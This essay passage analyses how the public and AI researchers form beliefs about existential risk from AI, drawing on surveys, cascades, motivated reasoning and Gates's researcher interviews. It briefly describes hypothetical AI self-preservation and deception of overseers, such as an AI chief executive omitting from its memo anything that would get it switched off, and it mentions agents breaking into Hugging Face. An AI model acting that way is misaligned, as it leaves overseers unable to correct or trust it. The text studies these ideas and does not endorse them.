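The same calculation applies to people who worry about AI. If Ana and Ben had said "danger", everyone after them would have agreed that AI was dangerous. A newcomer to a circle of worried friends can easily mistake their agreement for many independent assessments. Ben Pace, replying to Salamon's essay, recalled a period at university when he would only spend time with people who cared about existential risk, because others seemed unimportant and dull. Someone who chooses friends that way will hear few people say "safe".

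Unlike the people in the model, real people can explain their reasons. Carla could say that she expects AI to be safe but that her own evidence suggested danger. Dev would then know her evidence as well as her conclusion. The model doesn't show how often cascades happen in debates about AI, but it shows that a large group can reach agreement based on very little evidence.

### Misjudging how worried others are

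If pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about AI, surveys should find that many are privately worried and underestimate how many others are. No study seems to have tested this for AI, but researchers have tested it for similar subjects. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2025) found that Americans underestimate how much their society cares about future generations, and suggests that correcting this mistake might encourage people to act together on long-term problems.

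Research on climate change gives some reason to doubt that learning how many others share a concern makes people more willing to act. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated how many others believe that humans cause climate change. Telling participants the true figure had little effect on what they were willing to do. Either their willingness did not depend on how many others agreed, or one sentence about a survey is too weak a substitute for seeing that their neighbours are worried.

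People misjudge how worried others are, just as they misjudge what others believe. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* compares 467 Irish farmers with 1,200 other people. Every group underestimated how worried the public was about climate change. However, the more worried people were, the more worried they thought others were, an error called *false consensus*. People who fear AI may therefore give higher estimates of how common that fear is than people who don't, and both groups may still underestimate it.

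The climate results may not carry over to AI. Most people accept that humans cause climate change, so there is a majority whose size others can underestimate. Pluralistic ignorance about AI would require a similar majority who privately take the risk seriously. If most people are privately calm about AI, those who think their neighbours are calm are right.

### Motives and avoidance

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion one would like to reach. An engineer whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has a financial motive to find the argument for AI risk weak. Professional identity can also be a motive, since taking the argument seriously would require a researcher who has spent twenty years on AI to consider that the work may have been harmful. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, has described this kind of resistance to the argument in himself.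 Political loyalty is another motive. People who first hear the argument from a politician they dislike may look harder for flaws in it.

People can learn to overlook signs of failure without lying, as Salamon's account of teaching mathematics illustrates. Some months into her work as a tutor, she realised that she had been unconsciously cueing her students to act as though her explanations made sense. She felt rewarded each time a student seemed to understand, so she gradually learned to stop noticing when they didn't. A developer who feels relieved whenever a safety test goes well could learn to overlook bad results in a similar way.

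Intelligence is not much protection against biased reasoning. Yudkowsky cites experiments by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, in which people examined arguments against their own political views more critically than arguments in favour. Those who knew most about politics were more prone to this, because they could think of more objections. So a good scientist might be more likely than other people to dismiss an argument about AI for bad reasons.

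The evidence on AI itself is thin. The closest result is Meikle's finding, described above, that people rejected unwelcome implications of growth they had predicted themselves. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but people may also have had sound reasons to doubt that the implications followed. A better test would vary people's motives while keeping the arguments the same. For example, researchers could pay half the participants in shares of AI companies and the other half in shares of unrelated firms, then ask both groups to rate the same arguments for and against the risk.

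People can also have motives to believe in the risk. Some earn their living from AI safety, and an organisation that trains people to think about the risk can raise money more easily if the risk is large. Friendships matter as well. Pace later found work through the trust he had built among people concerned with rationality and existential risk, and anyone in that position would have something to lose by deciding that the risk was small.

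People can also avoid the subject entirely. Salamon suspects that some people who kept away from it for fear that it would destabilise them could do useful technical work on AI alignment. People who avoid the subject may not be consciously afraid. Many who told her that the risk was "only abstract" to them burst into tears or showed other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. Her observation suggests that some people who seem calm about extinction are avoiding a real fear, whereas Yudkowsky took such calm as a sign that people think of extinction as they do of events in myths and novels. Both rely on anecdotal evidence.

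*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people generally react badly to warnings about existential risk from AI, partly because they avoid reminders of death. It points to the lack of strong evidence that prominent warnings have made the public more interested in regulating AI. Avoidance could explain that, but so could disbelief, more urgent worries, or not knowing what to ask for. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting people choose among articles about AI risk, only some of which mention death. People who find the risk silly should have little interest in any of them, while people who are avoiding a fear should mainly turn down the ones that mention death.

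Avoiding the subject isn't always a mistake. For a person who can do nothing about AI, thinking about extinction is immediately distressing and has little practical benefit. Many people told Salamon that CFAR had made them confident enough to try to do something, but she knows of at least one who later decided that this confidence was misplaced.

### The case for deference

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disagrees with the view, assumed so far, that relying on other people is an obstacle to good judgement. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he argues that most people are right to ignore convincing arguments for strange conclusions.

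When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

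A listener can be right to hear a convincing argument and barely change their mind. Suppose they give a strange claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, and then hear a convincing argument for it. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, the argument is no evidence and the probability should stay at 5 per cent. If the listener is slightly discerning, and would be convinced by the arguments for 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, the probability should rise to about 7 per cent. For an expert who would be convinced by the arguments for 90 per cent of true claims but only 9 per cent of false ones, it should rise to about 34 per cent. The same argument therefore justifies different reactions in different people.

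Alexander adds that taking arguments seriously can be dangerous. He mentions a man who became a fundamentalist because of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He also suggests that educated people, including engineers, may become terrorists partly because nobody has ever fooled them with a clever argument, so they have not learned to distrust such arguments. He thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time. Salamon has come to share some of this concern. She thinks defences such as the absurdity heuristic, and the habit of saying "I don't know" when one has little legitimate evidence, can get in the way of thinking about AI risk, but she warns that weakening them can leave people less able to detect certain kinds of false claim.

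Alexander's strategy depends on having the right people to defer to. Professors of ancient history have examined the evidence that Velikovsky used, and they agree that he was wrong. If they had never looked at it, their agreement could be a cascade. A law student who commented on the essay gave *Buck v. Bell* as an example of experts failing. In that 1920s case, the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, with very convincing legal and scientific arguments behind it. The only justice who dissented gave no reasons. The case supports Alexander's distrust of clever arguments, but anyone who deferred to the Court would have accepted the arguments for sterilisation.

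It is much harder to say whom to believe about AI risk. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, but they vary in how well they know the arguments, and skill at building AI systems doesn't by itself make someone a good judge of claims about what goals future systems will have. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but a researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry more about harm it is doing now. People who have examined the argument step by step also disagree. Carlsmith puts the risk above 10 per cent, while Thorstad finds the case for it unpersuasive.

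Someone who defers to people who disagree with each other should end up uncertain. If half of the people they trust put the risk at 10 per cent and half at 0.1 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which is far from dismissing it. The average also depends heavily on who is included. People who study existential risk full time have usually examined the argument most closely, but many chose the work because they already believed in the risk. Even someone who has given up on judging the argument must therefore use some judgement in choosing whom to trust. They can at least ask each expert which steps of the argument they accept or reject, and whether they reached that view before hearing what their colleagues thought.

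Alexander doesn't want everyone to defer. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs, since only they can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

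## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

In autumn 2026, a majority of Americans told a pollster that AI could destroy humanity. This would be surprising if most people brush off the argument about AI risk, as Salamon reported. But people can agree with an alarming statement without having thought about it before. Better evidence is whether they bring up the danger unprompted and where they rank it among their other concerns.

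### Agreement when pollsters raise the subject

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults a similar question online for the news outlet Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of a moderate risk, but only the three groups combined (63 per cent) come close to that figure.

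Both polls came soon after prominent warnings. Public First began its interviews just after current and former employees of Anthropic had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so some respondents may have been repeating the headlines. But opinion on a broader question hardly changed between March, before the summer's incidents with AI agents, and September, when 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Many people could still have changed their minds in opposite directions, which only interviewing the same people twice would reveal.

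Only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival, while 13 per cent had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Yet people know far more about their daily lives than about the future of AI. More people probably answered the survival question because it asked how they felt, and they can report a worry without a theory of what will happen.

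Many of those who were worried may also have had a different danger in mind from the one Carlsmith describes, in which AI systems seek power for themselves. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears a dictator using AI may never have considered the danger Carlsmith describes.

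Deference to party leaders doesn't explain the answers very well. President Trump had rejected a slowdown and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning artificial superintelligence, yet the same share of voters on the right and on the left, 17 per cent, told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was 61 per cent on the right and 72 per cent on the left. People may still have been deferring to someone else, such as the heads of AI companies who were calling for slower development that week.

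### Unprompted mention and rank

Every month, Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question about what they think is the most important problem facing the country. From January to July 2026, no more than 1 per cent in any month named the advancement of computers or technology, and AI had no category of its own (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 12 per cent named immigration. Most of the July interviews took place before the attack on Hugging Face became public, but technology was still at 1 per cent in each of the next two readings in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series.

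This is hard to reconcile with the 17 per cent who say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Even if everyone in Gallup's technology category was thinking of extinction, they would amount to less than a tenth of that 17 per cent, unless Gallup put many such answers in another category. Some people who choose the most extreme answer in an online poll presumably don't mean it literally.

People mention AI more often when asked about existential risks. In a survey from before August 2024, cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when asked an open question of this kind. Both figures are far below the shares who agree once a pollster has raised the subject, though they may well have risen since.

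Rankings of voters' concerns are less consistent. Just before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. However, UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reported a September Emerson poll that placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and petrol prices. In a Pew poll that asked voters an open question, government ethics came second to the economy with 9 per cent, so at most 9 per cent can have named AI.

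The highest ranking for AI came from Chapman University's annual survey of fears, which covered 1,221 adults in April 2026 and asked specifically about AI for the first time. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news article, reports that harm to the political process from AI came third, with 51.9 per cent afraid or very afraid, and harm to the economy seventh, with 49.7 per cent. Corrupt officials came first with 61.1 per cent. The AI ranks are uncertain, since only 2.2 percentage points separate third place from seventh and the sampling error on each figure is nearly 3 points either way. Respondents could also say they were very afraid of everything on the list, so a high rank is another measure of how many people agree with a concern when prompted.

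None of these rankings is about extinction. A voter who cares about AI policy may be thinking of jobs or of a data centre proposed nearby. In a poll that EconoTimes also reports, 72 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Coleman and colleagues' ranking did include extinction, which came near the bottom.

High agreement combined with a low rank suggests, but doesn't prove, that many people haven't worked out what their worry implies. Only 1 per cent of Gallup's July sample named the environment, pollution or climate change, though many Americans have thought about climate change for decades. Gallup also asks about the country's problems today, and a person may reasonably leave out a danger that seems remote or that nobody seems able to reduce. A respondent who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and is certain to struggle with next month's rent can name the cost of living without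 contradicting themselves. Comparing different polls can't distinguish such people from those who agreed with a survey statement and then forgot about it. Researchers need to ask the same people several questions, as in Coleman and colleagues' study.

### How the question changes the answer

Public First reported that 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Public First's 48 per cent probably includes many people who don't want a complete halt, because those who prefer a slower pace have to pick "pause" or "continue" if a pollster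 gives them nothing in between.

Differences are much larger when people have to estimate a probability. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median estimates were a 5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI.

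In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute asked instead for answers in the form "1 in X". Participants first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10,000,000). The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

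| | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Anyone with a settled estimate of 2 per cent would have written "1 in 50" on the scale that included lightning deaths and future presidents. The median participant instead made extinction by AI a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president. Most people seem to have had only a vague sense that extinction was very unlikely, and to have chosen a number that looked small on the scale they were given. Two per cent looks small because most percentages that people meet in ordinary life lie between 1 and 99, but on a scale with such rare events, a small number is one in millions.

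The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and either could have changed the answers, so it doesn't establish that the lower figure is the public's real opinion. A survey could separate the two effects by giving some people percentages with very unlikely examples (0.0003 per cent for lightning) and others odds with ordinary examples (1 in 6 for rolling a five). The result still weakens the earlier argument that the public can't have much trouble imagining extinction because its median estimate is as high as 5 per cent. The public may give a figure close to zero when asked in another way.

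The institute's experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups also answered in percentages. Many of the experts had a number in mind before the tournament, so a change of format should affect them less. However, the follow-up covered only the public, and even a hundredth of the effect it found would change an estimate several thousandfold.

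### AI researchers' dates and probabilities

AI researchers' forecasts about AI also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts put the chance of each at 10 per cent and 50 per cent.

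| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two dates were 69 years apart, although they should be close together, since occupations are made up of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. In the previous year's survey the gap was 104 years (2060 and 2164). AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a priest and the trust others place in them, while "task" makes them think of a test that a machine might pass. AI Impacts published a newer edition of its survey in September 2026, so the 2023 dates aren't current forecasts, but they show how much a researcher's forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

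The questions about extinction produced a smaller inconsistency. When AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked how likely the same outcome was because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's study made the same mistake about the invasion of Poland. The medians may overstate the inconsistency, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent if a modest share of respondents give slightly higher answers.

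AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97 per cent of all respondents answered one of the two types of question that mentioned extinction, and 95 per cent answered the other. Few unworried respondents can therefore have skipped these questions, but worried researchers could still have been more willing to take the survey.

Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Such a spread of probabilities could easily come from considering the arguments on both sides or from guessing, and the survey included no question about their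 reasons. Like the public, researchers seldom rank the danger first, as in the survey that Responsible AI UK described.

### What researchers know about the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking why researchers hold the views they do. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. He recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from the Cambridge fellowship on AI safety where he was working. People who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

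Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
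|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
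| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that experts hold one of two world views. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The evidence is that agreement with some statements correlates with agreement with others. These correlations show that certain beliefs go together, but they would also appear if most researchers stood somewhere in the middle, so they do not show that researchers fall into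 two camps. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought these risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible.

On average, safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to expect self-preservation drives, but the groups differed much more over whether people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. In terms of Carlsmith's argument, academics and engineers seem more doubtful that people would fail to correct a dangerous system than that it would try to preserve itself. However, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), so the column probably describes only seven people.

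Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", a central part of the argument for existential risk from AI. He found that 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but his results show that at least 37 per cent had, and more if anyone chose "heard of it".

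Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning. Forty-three per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. Most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half expected advanced systems to develop self-preservation drives, which is a large part of that idea.

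The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, although Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated" with lower estimates of the risk. Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Other comparisons involve very few people. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. In a group of about 23 people, that is a difference of three answers.

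Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The reverse is equally possible, since people who think the risk is silly have little reason to read about it. Much of the correlation could also come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and chose those jobs because they were worried. Recalculating the correlation without them would test this. Familiarity with AI itself can go with less fear. In Chapman's survey, 46 per cent of people who used AI tools every week feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used them.

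Field also assigned respondents at random to read one of four passages, which is a better way to test whether learning about the risk changes minds. Three of the passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. They reacted similarly to the different passages, though they found Russell's the most convincing.

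Field takes this as support for the idea that people hold robust, coherent world views that they find hard to revise, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing their answers afterwards would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which would be a very large effect for a text that takes less than five minutes to read. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat, but could still have missed a moderate effect.

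The written comments are in some ways more informative than the ratings. One respondent objected to drawing conclusions from a trend line, since by that logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length that physics allows. Another argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have no motivations of their own. Both identified the step in the argument they reject, as someone with a considered view should be able to do. A third complained only of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field published only a selection of the comments, so readers cannot tell how common each kind was.

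In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI firms expressed their concern much more openly by signing an open letter. Signing takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey, and worried engineers who read the letter learn that many colleagues feel the same. The number of signatures doesn't measure what share of the industry is worried, because people who disagree with the letter or fear for their jobs don't sign it. A signature also doesn't show whether someone examined the argument for years or signed because people they respect already had.

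## Interviews with researchers and scientists' own accounts

Unlike a questionnaire, an interview allows the interviewer to ask for a reason, object to it and see whether the person has an answer. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. The statements in Field's survey came from Gates's transcripts.

### Ninety-seven conversations

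According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates recalled in an online comment that usually fewer than 5 per cent of those invited agreed to take part, which would mean about 1,800 invitations or more. The people who accepted were disproportionately friendly and sociable, or wanted the fee. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so concern about the subject was not their reason for volunteering.

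The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked about the researchers' hopes and worries about AI, and what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Gates then asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do any human job, such as running a company, and presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them (a case of instrumental convergence), and that this is also dangerous.

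| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | – | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | – | 41% |
| Said at some point that such advanced AI would happen | 73 of 97 | 75% |
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 of 95 | 58% |
| Called the shutdown argument valid at some point | 55 of 91 | 60% |
| Said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something | 24 of 58 | 41% |
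| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs five to six months later | 42 of 82 | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work five to six months later | 12 of 82 | 15% |

The figures for the two arguments depend heavily on a counting rule. The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gave 55 researchers for the alignment argument and 40 against. But 58 researchers called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 must have said both. Counting all 58 as opponents would have put 61 per cent against the argument. An assistant labelled most of the answers, with some help from Gates. The labelling was not blind, and Gates did not check all of it.

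Some of those 18 or more people may have changed their minds during the conversation. Others may have accepted one part of a two-part question and rejected the other. A person can agree that AI systems will never do exactly what their designers intended and still deny that this is dangerous, as Thorstad does with his example of a machine that cares slightly too much about green tea.

Researchers needed little preparation to accept the alignment argument. Thirty of the 55 who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment, and roughly 53 per cent of the researchers new to the term accepted it, compared with 64 per cent of those who knew it. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that those who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37) and to be cited more often. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting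 for multiple comparisons, so some could be due to chance.

The lasting effects are also hard to interpret. About 45 per cent of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported one, against about 60 per cent of the rest. Gates asked only whether there had been an effect, so the unconvinced may have moved towards the argument or become surer that it was wrong. There was no comparison group, and some people may have said yes out of politeness to an interviewer they had liked. Reports of new actions are more concrete, but they don't match what people had said earlier. None of the 13 researchers who had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said no to such work or given no answer.

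### One conversation from start to finish

*Interview with cvgig* (2022) is the transcript of a conversation with a computational neuroscientist whom Gates identifies only as cvgig. Asked about the dangers of AI, cvgig named government surveillance and military targeting. cvgig admitted having trouble speculating about the world in 50 years, but expected "the same news with a different veneer". cvgig thought society might collapse, but more likely from climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war than from AI.

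cvgig doubted that AI would ever be able to do every job. Progress looked exponential, cvgig argued, but every curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at the beginning. cvgig also argued that researchers would get stuck when their systems reached a limit, because they did not understand why the systems worked. Gates replied that companies such as OpenAI had made unexpected progress without that understanding. cvgig conceded that this might continue but remained sceptical, and added that a dislike of that kind of work might be biasing the answer.

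cvgig then "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, but for a different reason from the usual one. Society could never agree on what an AI chief executive should aim for, and companies and governments already abuse people. Gates pointed out that it might be hard to make a system do what even one person wants. cvgig agreed again, and said that a large system that nobody understands could cause a very long list of problems.

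To illustrate the shutdown argument, Gates described an AI chief executive that must send its human overseers a one-page memo before it acts. The AI leaves out whatever might make them switch it off, because it can't make a profit once it is off. cvgig objected that nobody sensible would tell such a system to maximise profit instead of people's happiness. This doesn't answer the argument, since a system that is switched off can't make people happy either, and Gates had said that the incentive to avoid shutdown would arise with any goal. cvgig then said that simple goals produce bad results in large, complex systems, and compared this with the way tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. When Gates distinguished such errors from a system that plans against people, cvgig said that the problem would be much worse with general AI, but did not say whether such a system would seek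 power.

cvgig had not heard of AI alignment. To work on it, they would need to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk within a few years, or that their own research contributed to the problem. At the end, cvgig reported no particular change of mind and didn't usually expect interviews to cause one. That may not have been the last word, since seven of the 19 researchers who gave Gates the same answer later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

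cvgig fits none of the four conditions neatly. They had little to say about the distant future, a considered doubt about the speed of progress, and an objection to the shutdown argument that they had apparently made up on the spot. Someone who met cvgig at a party might have heard only the remark about profit.

### What the objections reveal

Gates first published 11 transcripts, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. A reader commented that people in AI safety tend to assume AI researchers haven't thought much about the risk, but that many of the researchers in the transcripts knew the arguments well and held nuanced views. Gates replied that most people in the larger sample had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment. Gates had chosen five of the 11 individually, and those five had thought about alignment an unusual amount. The reader had therefore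 generalised from an unrepresentative group, though Gates belongs to the alignment community and was not a neutral judge of how carefully sceptics had thought.

Some researchers' answers suggest that they had no settled view. Of the 30 who said at some point that AI able to do any job would never exist, nine also estimated when it might arrive. Four of the nine thought it would take more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 and two said less than 50. In the four transcripts that the analysts checked, the estimate came after the denial.

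Others relied on what looks like an unexamined intuition. Some thought that machines could not be creative in the way humans are, or found it strange that people could make something smarter than themselves. Gates answered that evolution had produced human intelligence, so engineers might produce it too. Someone who had thought their objection through should have a reply to this, such as that evolution took an immense amount of time and that engineers cannot copy what they don't understand.

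*Deference* appeared most clearly in many researchers' assumption that governments, leading companies or society in general had safety measures or would introduce them. Like the bystanders who heard the student's seizure, each could leave the problem to somebody else. But a computer vision researcher who leaves AI safety to specialists is following an ordinary division of labour, and any mistake would be about how many of those specialists exist.

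In the most common objections to both arguments, researchers identified a specific step they disputed, as people with *considered views* do. They said that designers would not give an AI system a goal that made it resist shutdown, that people or other AI systems would supervise it, and that tests would reveal faults before release. They also said that perfect alignment is unnecessary, since people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 considered other large-scale risks more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the interview period, which may have made nuclear war seem more pressing to the researchers Gates interviewed later.

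However, a label such as "there will be human oversight" doesn't show how much thought a researcher has given to that answer. One researcher may have just come up with it, while another may know Carlsmith's worry that a capable system could recognise what its testers want, and have a reason to think overseers would catch it anyway. The difference only becomes clear in the next few minutes of conversation, so the transcripts are more useful than the totals.

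The transcripts show that many researchers who had never heard of AI alignment could discuss the argument sensibly for most of an hour. They don't show how often researchers reason about AI risk unprompted. Salamon's scientist could change the subject to lunch, which is harder for someone who has agreed to a paid interview. Gates also skipped some questions when people seemed frustrated or unlikely to be interested, and those people may have been the most like Salamon's scientist.

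Gates finished the interviews eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used GPT-3 as the example of an impressive system. The most common reason for thinking that AI would never do every job was that progress at the time gave no sign of it. That objection is weaker now that METR has measured a model on tasks that take people 16 hours or more. Some researchers had said they would work on alignment only if present systems showed alignment problems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their designers did not intend. The objections about oversight and the choice of goals don't depend in the same way on what AI systems had done by 2022.

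### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Bengio had worked for years on the immediate harms of AI. In an interview published by Obsolete, he argued that people don't have to choose between addressing those harms and addressing existential risk.

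In blog posts from 2023 and 2024, Bengio explained why he had set existential risk aside for so long. He recalled that he had known about the arguments for years but had expected human-level AI to be at least decades away. He thought he had also avoided the subject partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work. ChatGPT convinced him that the danger might be much closer.

Bengio expected human-level AI to be far off, as most of his colleagues did, and he reasonably revised that judgement when the facts changed. Wanting to think well of his work, however, is motivated reasoning, which could have kept him from asking whether a danger 50 years away already deserved some research. He may be right that both played a part, but he couldn't easily tell how much each contributed, because he was looking back after he had changed his mind.

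In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, an error known as *hindsight bias*. Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, but a scientist who has come to find the argument for existential risk convincing may feel that it was always plainly convincing. The scientist may then remember an ordinary error about timing as a refusal to consider the argument.

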